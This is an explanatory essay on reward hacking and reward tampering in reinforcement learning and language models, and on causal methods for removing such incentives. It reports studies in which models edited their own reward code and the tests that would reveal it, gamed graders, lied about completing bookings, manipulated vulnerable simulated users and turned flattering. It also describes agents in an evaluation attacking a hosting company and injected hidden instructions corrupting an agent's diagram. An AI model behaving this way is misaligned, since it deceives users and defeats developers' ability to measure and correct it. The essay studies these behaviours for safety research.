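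Hacking also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

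In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty used in RLHF worked only as a form of early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different penalty and a less strict definition of hacking than that of Skalse and colleagues. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation c. Hacking means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy gets. If we measure both improvements over the reference policy in standard deviations, then

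true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − c²) χ²)] / c

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the new policy behaves. It is the average squared relative change in how often each state-action pair occurs. With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, and a small change in those can lead to very different situations. A driver who steers slightly to the left at every moment soon leaves the road. The chi-squared penalty also measures the change in which situations the policy reaches, and it prevented hacking better than the KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF. It still needs a reference policy worth staying near. Like early stopping, it may exclude excellent policies that behave very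 differently from the reference.

Designers can instead update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to those containing answers that the current policy is likely to produce. For example, if the policy now gives an answer three times as often as when people rated it, that answer gets three times the weight. Periodically retraining the reward model this way significantly improved results on summaries and chatbot answers without new human labels. Reweighting can't help with answers that nobody rated, though, and a policy that has changed a lot will produce many of them.

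### Allowing for doubt about the reward

Another remedy is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. In Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the agent trains several copies of its value estimate and gives the reward less weight where the copies disagree or where raters disagree about an action. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents than with standard methods in grid worlds, and similar benefits in simulated robotics tasks.

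The raters in these experiments were simulated. The method also assumes that errors are largest where uncertainty is high. If five raters all failed to look under the rug, they would agree that the room was clean, and the agent would trust the reward where it was wrong. The cautious robot in inverse reward design has the same weakness, because it avoids lava only if it has some reason to doubt its reward there.

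### Changing the instructions

In Roth and colleagues' games, all five models they tested this way hacked less when the prompt explicitly forbade it, but they did not stop altogether. Threatening a model with replacement made little difference on average, though models from Anthropic and Google hacked slightly less under pressure.

During training, Anthropic's researchers changed one line of the prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. One explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want only when its hacking goes against instructions. Because the technique does not stop the hacking itself, developers still need to repair the tests that the model exploits.

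Designers can also intervene after training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Qwen3.5-27B on tasks from ImpossibleBench. They found a direction in the network's internal activity associated with hacking by comparing its activity when it was planning a hack with its activity when it was declining one. While the model runs, their method limits activity in that direction only when it passes a threshold. This significantly reduced hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in coding tasks also worked in other kinds of task. Adding principles against hacking to the prompt also worked well, although the researchers expect such instructions to lose their effect over long tasks.

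Their data came from only 103 recorded attempts by one model, 42 of which ended in a hack. They did not train the model against their detector, and they warn that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity under such training. Environments that reveal hacks carry a similar risk. If developers train on the planted hacks they catch, a model may learn to avoid those and keep using hacks that nobody planted.

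### Do written or learned rewards fail sooner?

No experiment has yet fairly compared written rewards with learned ones. In Pan and colleagues' tasks, four of nine flawed written rewards did no harm as networks grew, while Gao and colleagues' learned rewards failed under enough optimisation. But Pan and colleagues chose their flaws by hand, and the two groups measured optimisation differently. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare even two training methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain.

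Wang and colleagues argue that where a reward comes from matters less than the fact that every reward compresses many qualities into one score. When several behaviours get the same score, training favours whichever is easiest to produce. This explains why both kinds of reward fail, but not which fails first.

Learned and written rewards seem to fail differently. A learned reward is unreliable on almost any behaviour its raters have not judged, so errors appear gradually as the policy moves away from familiar behaviour. A written reward applies the same rule everywhere and fails where the designer left something out, which may be far from the agent's early behaviour. That would explain why Gao and colleagues saw smooth curves and Pan and colleagues saw sudden changes. Where a program can check the whole task, as with a formal proof, a written reward can probably be optimised much harder before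 it fails. Where a program can check only part of the task, the record of recent coding models suggests that capable agents quickly find what the check misses.

Trial and error can also make a written reward look safer than it is. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* found that designers tend to tune a reward until one learning algorithm does well with it, and that the reward may then work badly with others. Even after months of adjustment with a weak agent, a reward may never have been tested with a strong one.

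A fair comparison of written and learned rewards would use tasks whose true outcome researchers can measure but keep hidden, such as the health of simulated patients. One group would write rewards, and another would collect human comparisons at the same cost. Researchers would then train the same set of agents, of several sizes, on each reward for much longer than usual. They would record how much compute each agent used before its true return peaked, and how far the return fell afterwards. They should repeat the experiment with designers and raters free to make corrections during training, as careful developers do. If written rewards withstood more training only when nobody could correct them, the best choice would depend on how quickly people can notice a failure.

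## Do trained agents try to influence what rewards them?

People can correct a failing reward only if they notice the failure, and an agent that can influence its own scores may be able to hide it. Causal analysis predicts that such an agent has an incentive to do so, though Everitt and colleagues claim only that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. If the reward function already gives every state the highest possible reward, for example, the agent gains nothing by changing it. They also expect the incentive to matter mainly for agents capable enough to act on it, and in 2021 they thought most agents weren't.

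### What an agent could tamper with

An agent can tamper with its reward function by changing the program that computes the reward, or the feedback used to train that program. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. If a manufacturer updates an agent's reward function over a wireless link, the agent could forge an update.

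An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself, as with the self-driving car whose GPS wrongly shows that it has arrived. Whether changing the inputs counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. Turning its head changes what a robot's camera sees but is normal use, whereas putting a picture in front of the lens is tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot has some reason to leave the camera alone if it also needs the images to navigate. It doesn't have this reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

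When a person supplies the reward, the agent may be able to change what she wants, which is different from deceiving her. A rater who gives a high score to a room with rubbish hidden under the rug would lower the score if she looked under the rug. But a user whom a recommender has polarised may know exactly what she has read and still stand by her rating, so showing her the facts doesn't correct it.

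The boat in CoastRunners did none of these things, because its scoring program worked as written and received accurate information.

### Is reward the agent's goal?

Alexander Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, doubts that training usually produces agents that seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward shapes an agent's policy without becoming its main goal.

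Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Later the robot works out what the button does. Training has never strengthened a rule for pressing it, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to start. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

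Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward needn't produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a maze's exit, and the exit is the only red object in every training maze, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't show that real agents will learn to tamper with their reward, because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every possible action, so it may never discover that tampering increases its reward.

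Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO, and he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. He accepts that an agent that presses the button by chance early in training will learn to press it again, and advises designers to keep it out of reach until the agent understands what it does. He also accepts that training on many different tasks could reinforce reasoning about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without the pleasure. That seems to conflict with his thesis, although he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward in the brain.

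*Agency from a causal perspective*, a post by MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, suggests a reply. It identifies a system's goal by the changes the system adapts to. For example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because water makes the grass green, and he would probably stop if his grass needed no water. A goal in this sense, like the utility in a causal diagram, only has to help predict behaviour, so nobody has to find a representation of reward inside the agent.

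This reply is convincing when the agent could learn from the route in question during training. If a recommender has shown thousands of political posts and earned more clicks each time, both views predict that it will show more of them. Their predictions differ when an agent first discovers a way to influence its reward after training. An agent that acts as if it were maximising reward should use it, while Turner's robot should carry on collecting rubbish. Most available experiments test only cases where the two views agree.

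### Influence that training can discover

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike asked whether a learner designed to ignore the future would still learn to influence it. They built a simple test in which an agent can cooperate, giving up some reward now to get more at the next step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating loses the agent 1 point immediately and gains it 3 points one step later. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 counts only the immediate loss, so it should never cooperate.

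Some of their agents learned to cooperate anyway. The cause was population-based training, which runs several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. This outer process compared the learners on rewards collected over many steps, so it favoured those that had raised their own later rewards. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without the outer process. Both methods passed when the researchers kept moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, because another learner then benefited from its influence.

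The same thing happened in their simulated recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Recommenders under population-based training performed better partly by changing which users came back and what those users liked. Selection alone was enough to produce this behavior, so no recommender needed to represent its users' future tastes. This supports the causal researchers' view that a system can behave as if it had an incentive that nobody deliberately gave it. It also shows that a diagram of the inner learner can leave out an incentive created by the training process around it.

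The simulation is weak evidence about real recommenders, partly because its designers added the outer process to study it. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-like support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

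The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who gave good ratings in response. In the booking task, for example, a model might claim to have made a booking when the system had returned an error. In the therapy setting, it might encourage a user with an addiction to take the drug he was asking about.

The team then made only 2 percent of the users vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect to see only two with vulnerable users, and would see none about 13 percent of the time. Adding safety training, or using another language model to remove bad answers from the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

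The users were language models, and the researchers wrote the characters who rewarded manipulation. But an incident at OpenAI suggests that the basic mechanism also works outside simulations. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is not known how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

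These results match the behaviour of the block-throwing agents in Uesato and colleagues' game and the models in MONA's experiments. Agents often learn to influence their score when training rewards them for it and they can find a way. Turner would expect this too, since all these agents earned reward for the behaviour during training.

### Language models that edited their own reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing the disputed case in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks, each of which let it earn reward through a more serious form of cheating than the last. In early tasks, the model could agree with a user's politics or overpraise poor work. Later, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished jobs.

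The team then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could read and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. In 32,768 trials, the model changed its reward 45 times, and in seven of those it also edited the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

The rate of 45 in 32,768 is only about 0.14 percent. But if the trained model's true rate were one in 100,000, the team would have expected less than one case, so the difference from the comparison model is almost certainly real. Training the model to stop flattering users made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

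This is evidence against the strongest version of Turner's view, because the model tampered with a reward program without having been rewarded for doing so. It fits his actual position better, because he had conceded that reward on many different tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, and the curriculum rewarded a series of dishonest ways to raise a score. The experiment had no control group that trained for as long on tasks with no way to cheat, so it can't show whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

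In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues later partly replicated Denison and colleagues' result with a different method. They used several of the same tasks with OpenAI models that had already had safety training. The models could find ways to cheat without any curriculum if they were allowed to try a task repeatedly and reflect on their scores. When the team used such attempts to train GPT-4o-mini, the model edited its own reward function, though again very rarely.

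*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a bad poem that satisfies a crude scoring rule. The trained model was more likely to choose a less knowledgeable grader for its work. When asked to design reward functions, it also wrote ones that gave it the highest score. The model learned by imitating the examples, not from reward, so the result is more about how cheating generalises than about how reward becomes a goal.

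Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give an outside assessment of such experiments in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all the important aspects of that property, and had results that would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

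The reviewers gave Denison and colleagues' study the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on all three counts. They accepted that models can generalise from simple cheating to reward tampering, but doubted that the training conditions would arise naturally. A second study of reward hacking, by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, did slightly better because the reviewers thought it measured the right thing. The reviewers concluded that the evidence for reward hacking as a contributor to loss of control was "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

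None of the 19 studies received the top rating for how well its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and they note that the verdict was no stronger even with this selection. They didn't rate the work of Krueger's or Williams's teams, but by the same standards both would probably lose marks for relying on simulated users.

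An incident in July 2026 provided evidence from outside such experiments. Hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records. Also, an agent might want a passing score because it had come to value scores or because it regarded passing as the task.

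### When the agent can change what people want

If an agent tries to influence the people who judge it, designers have to decide whether it should serve the preferences those people had before or the ones they have now. Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues examined this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They extended the MDP by adding a variable θ for the person's current preferences. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ as well as the state:

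reward at step t = R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)
probability of the next situation = T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θₜ)

In an ordinary assistance game, θ stays fixed. Here each value of θ gives a different ranking of the agent's options, and the model doesn't specify which ranking is right.

In an example with invented numbers, a recommender chooses one feed to show a user for ten days. A neutral user rates the apolitical feed 7 out of 10 each day and the political feed 5. A polarised user rates the political feed 9 and the apolitical feed 3. One day of the political feed polarises a neutral user for the rest of the period, while the apolitical feed leaves her neutral.

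If the recommender adds up the ratings she gives at the time, the political feed earns 5 + 9 × 9 = 86, and the apolitical feed earns 70. If her original preferences decide, the political feed is worth only 50. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives:

| Objective | What counts | Feed chosen here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment | Political | It pays to make her easier to please |
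| Final reward | Her preferences at the end, applied to the whole period | Political | It pays to win her over by the end |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | Apolitical | It holds her to views she may outgrow |
| Natural-shift reward | The preferences she would have had without the agent's influence | Apolitical | It ignores changes that she is glad the agent caused |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave her preferences on their natural course | Apolitical | It forbids helpful influence too |
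| Myopic reward | The present step alone | Apolitical | It fails if influence works within one step, and it gives up planning |
| Privileged reward | Preferences that someone has chosen as the right ones | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Unambiguous improvement | Only policies that every version of her finds at least as good as a safe default | Apolitical, if that is the default | One objecting version can block almost anything |

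The myopic objective chooses the apolitical feed only because the political one takes a day to change her mind.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they examine either allow unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious. They also show that existing training methods treat preferences as fixed, and so can reward an agent for changing them.

A better formula is unlikely to solve this, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the recommender offers difficult music instead of political posts. At first the user rates it 5, below the 7 she gives her usual songs. After a day of listening she has learned to appreciate it and rates it 9, while her old favourites now seem dull and get 3. Many people would be glad of this change, but the ratings and how they change are the same as in the political case. A recommender whose objective uses only this information must offer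 both the political feed and the difficult music, or neither. To treat them differently, designers have to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, as they do when they declare a state delicate.

Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem, since she may give one answer before the change and another after it. Designers could ask her in advance which kinds of influence she would accept, but that lets her earlier self decide. This is reasonable when the concern is political manipulation, but it suits education poorly because people often can't judge the benefits until they have learned something.

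### An experiment that would separate the two views

Researchers could test the disputed case by controlling what an agent learns about its reward before it gets a chance to tamper. They would start with identical copies of a capable language model and train them for the same length of time on the same kinds of task:

| Group | Can it influence its score during training? | Does it know how its score is computed? |
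|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes, and training rewards it for doing so | Yes |

After training, every model would face a choice it had never encountered. It could finish a task and receive no reward, or leave the task undone and set its reward to the maximum. The researchers would explain the consequences to all three groups and would not use the results for further training.

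Both views predict that many models in group C will take the reward. They disagree about group B, which understands the scoring but has never gained by interfering with it. Group B should also take the reward if reward has become the agent's goal, or if the agent reliably acts as though it had, but should usually finish the task if Turner is right. Group A would show whether knowing about the scoring during training makes any difference.

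The researchers could add a test based on an example from MacDermott and colleagues. A language model that matches its answers to users' politics might be trying to please users or to get more reward. In training, both goals lead to the same answers. To distinguish them, the researchers could leave a file where the model will find it, showing that a fact-checking program now assigns the reward. A model that aims to please should keep agreeing with the user, while one that aims for reward should start checking its facts. The information should come from a file because a model might treat an announcement in the prompt as an instruction.

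They would also have to rule out another reason for tampering. In a comment Turner quotes, Quintin Pope suggests that an agent might seize control of its reward button to stop anyone from changing its goals. The models should therefore also be able to switch the scoring off. An agent that wanted to protect its current goals might do this, but one that wanted reward would not.

The experiment should include models of several sizes, because an incentive that has no effect on a small model may affect a larger one. If only group C took the reward at every size, designers could prevent most tampering by repairing faulty tests and keeping the scoring process out of reach during training. If group B also took it, and did so more often in larger models, clean training tasks would not be enough, and the case for removing the incentive itself would be much stronger.

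## Can designers know the causal structure they rely on?

To remove an incentive, designers have to know which causal routes create it, and routes that run through people are hard to find. A recommender's designers might draw one node for a user's opinion, or separate nodes for her views on immigration, her trust in newspapers, her mood and her choice of friends. There is no agreed list of variables for a news feed, as there is for chess. If mood affects clicks but the designers leave it out of the diagram, the graphical test can't detect an incentive to change the user's mood.

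Records of past behaviour often don't show the direction of causation. For example, a recommender's logs might show that polarised users see more political posts. The posts may have polarised them, or the recommender may have sent political posts to people who were already polarised. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) acknowledges that the causal models these safety methods need are typically hard to learn, and that some researchers therefore doubt the methods are practical.

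Experiments can show which way a causal arrow points. If designers show political posts to randomly chosen users and those users' opinions shift more than other users' do, the posts caused the shift. A path-specific objective requires more information than such an experiment provides.

### What experiments can't reveal about a path

In the running example, designers could find the path-specific score of a political post by experiment if they could keep users neutral. They would show these users the post and measure the click rate, which would be 0.4.

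This can become impossible when the effect takes several steps. Suppose a post makes a user either excited or calm. Excited users become polarised, and calm users stay neutral. A user clicks only if she is both excited and polarised. The diagram has arrows from post to mood, from mood to opinion, and from both mood and opinion to click.

The designers want to count the effect of mood on clicks, except for the part that passes through opinion. For each user, they need to know her mood after the political post and the opinion she would have had after the apolitical one. Experiments show that each post excites half the users, but this could be true of two different populations:

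| | Both posts excite the same users | Each post excites different users |
|---|---|---|
| Users excited by the political post | 50% | 50% |
| Users excited by the apolitical post | 50% | 50% |
| Actual click rate, either post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path-specific score, apolitical post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path-specific score, political post | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first population, all users whom the political post excites would also have been polarised after the apolitical post, so they still click. In the second, they would have been calm and neutral after the apolitical post, so they don't click. With a small bonus of 0.1, the political post would be the better choice in the first population but the worse one in the second.

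No experiment can distinguish these populations, because nobody can show the same user both posts for the first time. Setting users' moods or opinions directly doesn't help either, since both populations respond to those changes the same way.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, derived graphical conditions for when controlled experiments can reveal a path-specific effect. Difficulty arises when a path that counts and one that doesn't run together from the action to a later variable and then separate, as they do here at mood. The calculation then needs two values of that variable for the same person, one for each path. The do-calculus, a standard set of rules for working out the effects of interventions, doesn't solve this problem. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific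 Effects*, note that its usual form doesn't apply to questions that nest one hypothetical situation inside another.

Designers can use a simulation to fill in the missing values by running the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once with each post, and recording both moods. But a simulation of either population would match every experiment, so the recorded moods depend on which population the programmer simulated.

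Designers can also assume that everyone excited by the apolitical post would be excited by the political one, in which case only the first population fits the data. This assumption may be plausible, but no experiment can confirm it. A third option is to change the objective to one that uses Farquhar and colleagues' fixed baseline. Designers then need only the click rate at the user's present opinion, which an experiment can measure if it can hold opinions constant.

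### Finding the decisions in a system

A diagram also has to show which variables are decisions and which are utilities. This is obvious for one program with a known reward, but less so for a system with several learned parts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They look for such agents in experimental data by changing the function for one variable and seeing which others adapt.

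An experimenter could test whether a recommender's choice of post is a decision by changing how simulated users react to political posts and then retraining the recommender. If it now recommends different posts, the choice is a decision. A thermometer isn't an agent, because it would report the temperature in the same way whatever people did with its readings. To test whether clicks are a utility, the experimenter changes what produces them and ensures that clicks affect nothing else. If the recommender still adapts, clicks are a utility.

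Ordinary methods for discovering causal structure may be misleading here. Many assume that the function for each variable is independent of the others, and Richens and Everitt point out that this amounts to assuming there are no agents. But Kenton and colleagues' method is hard to apply, because someone must choose the variables first, and few companies could change how real people react to posts and then retrain their systems to see what happens.

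### What a capable agent must have learned

Designers might not have to work out the causal structure themselves. If an agent performs well in many conditions, it may already have learned the structure, and designers could try to extract it.

Richens and Everitt studied an agent that makes a single decision in a changing environment. Each change alters some variables, for instance by fixing one at a chosen value, or picks at random among such alterations. The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training. They proved that if the agent always chooses optimally, its choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

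An invented example shows how the proof works. A doctor has to treat all her patients or none, without examining them. She gains 1 point for each sick patient she treats and loses 1 for each healthy one. An observer wants to know p, the probability that exposure to a germ makes someone ill. He tells the doctor that a share q of her patients were exposed and that the rest are certainly healthy. When q is high, she treats everyone, and when it is low, she treats nobody. Suppose she switches at q = 0.625. Treating and not treating must be equally good at that point, so

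0.625 × (2p − 1) − 0.375 = 0

and p is 0.8. If a similar procedure gives a different probability of illness for people who weren't exposed, exposure must affect illness. The observer has learned this without measuring anyone's health.

An agent that is only nearly optimal reveals an approximate causal model, which may omit weak links. Richens and Everitt also showed the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

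The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environmental variable that affects its utility. This holds for the doctor, whose score depends on who was already ill, but not for the recommender, whose posts change opinions, which then change clicks. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over part of the environment only if its decision affects its utility through that part, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases that incentive analysis is mainly about. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

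Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change the environment. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, where it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps to complete in order. Its chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that an observer can then work out every transition probability p from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

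√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, if p is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent would on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a button calls a lift with probability 0.8, and the agent must press it 100 times. One goal is for the lift to come at most r times, and the other is for it to come more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches about 80, and this switching point shows that the probability is about 0.8.

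The team tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues argue that this could help safety methods that need an accurate model, including those that remove incentives. More capable agents, for which long-term reward hacking is the greatest concern, would yield better models. This is a strong reply to the objection that nobody can learn the structure of a complicated environment, but it leaves several gaps in what designers would know.

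Extraction doesn't solve the problem of the two populations. Both theorems recover the effects of actions or interventions, and those effects are the same in the two populations. An agent could choose perfectly in either population, and we still couldn't tell from its policy which one it was in.

The observer also needs to know the variables and the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which instead needs a model of the environment and infers the goal. Designers who are unsure of both a trained agent's goal and what it has learned can't apply either method directly.

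Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Designers who make an agent short-sighted, as MONA does, therefore can't count on extracting a model of the environment from it. Even complete transition probabilities may not show whether mood affects opinion or the reverse when both change in the same step. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

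### Letting a language model draw the diagram

Language models encode a good deal about cause and effect in everyday tasks, so they can draft a causal diagram without experiments. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model build a causal influence diagram of each task before an agent started work. The diagram included utilities for being helpful and for avoiding harms such as privacy breaches. The agent received a written description of the diagram, and the model could update the diagram after each action.

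The team compared this method with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that stressed safety. On RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 tests involving risky code, the diagrams led every model to refuse more often:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% |

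For GPT-4o, the harmful code succeeded in 54 percent of tests with the safety prompt and 42 percent with the diagram. Refusals rose by 54 percentage points on risky phone tasks and by 13 points on AgentHarm, a test with openly harmful requests.

GPT-4o refused 80 percent of the risky phone tasks when it updated the diagram and 37 percent when it didn't, because some dangers appeared only after the task had begun. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turned out to be about planning a theft. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some agents less useful on harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages.

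These results show that the diagrams made the agents more cautious, but they don't show that the diagrams were correct. The software checked each diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but not for false or missing arrows. The team also didn't test deliberately wrong diagrams, so the benefit may have come from making the model name possible harms and keep track of them. An attacker can also alter the diagram. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes when they read messages containing hidden instructions.

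### A causal graph with no arrows

Errors in a causal model can be hard to notice, even when someone has measured the model's effect on safety. Madapathi's *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which reported that a planner using a learned causal graph violated safety rules in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for a planner using a Transformer.

When Madapathi repeated the experiments, he found that the model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The first version had reported that the learned graph differed from the true one by eight arrows, and had treated this as a precise result. The difference was eight because the true graph had eight arrows and the model had missed them all.

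The safety test hadn't revealed this because it didn't require knowledge of indirect effects. Every action directly set either the variable that determined safety or the one that determined success. The unsafe values also lay outside the range in the training data. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violations fell from 15.6 to 2 percent, and he withdrew the 36-fold claim.

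The new version uses seven random simulated systems in which actions affect safety only indirectly. A planner predicts the next three steps after each possible action and rejects actions that look unsafe. The table gives the planner's excess violations on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner that knows the true system and 1 is the score of one that assumes actions have no effect.

| Model used by the planner | 10 variables | 20 variables |
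|---|---|---|
| Causal, given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Causal, given the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best model without a causal graph | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal, learning its own variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |

When given the right variables, the causal model recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs on the smaller systems. Its safety advantage on those systems was within the noise, but it was clearer for actions that changed two variables at once, which were absent from every model's training data. When the causal model had to learn its own variables, it did worse than a model with no graph, because it applied each action to an internal variable that might not match the real one.

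This supports the objection about the list of variables. It also shows that a correct graph isn't enough, since the planner with the true graph still made many mistakes about how strongly the variables affected each other. The simulated systems had the same form as the causal model, which gave that model an advantage. Madapathi didn't test language models.

### Is it easier to model the world or the human?

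Preference learning avoids causal diagrams but needs a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Parts of either kind of model can be impossible to determine from any amount of data. The two populations of users both fit every experiment. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every choice a person makes also fits the opposite wants combined with the opposite biases.

The gap in designers' causal knowledge seems narrower, though. Experiments can test many of the individual arrows in a causal diagram, and designers can sometimes choose a baseline that avoids the questions experiments can't answer.

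How much designers need to know also depends on the causal method. MONA and decoupled approval mainly cut links in the training calculation, which designers control. A path-specific objective for opinions needs a model of how people would change without the agent's influence, which may be as hard to obtain as a model of how they choose. If the rest of the reward comes from human feedback, designers need both models.

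To find out which requirement is easier to meet, researchers could measure how wrong a causal diagram or a reward model can be before it leads to bad results. An outside group would write a simulation of users with dozens of variables and keep the code secret. Some teams would experiment on the simulated users, draw causal diagrams and train recommenders with path-specific objectives. Other teams would spend the same amount on collecting comparisons and fitting reward models. The outside group would then use standards fixed in advance to measure how much each recommender manipulated users and how well it served them.

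If teams with different lists of variables produced similarly good recommenders, the lack of an agreed list would matter little. If leaving out one or two variables usually made the recommenders manipulative again, while reward models worked well under quite different assumptions about human choice, preference learning would depend less on designers getting their assumptions right. Since real users may differ from simulated ones, each team should also use its model to predict the results of new experiments with volunteers.
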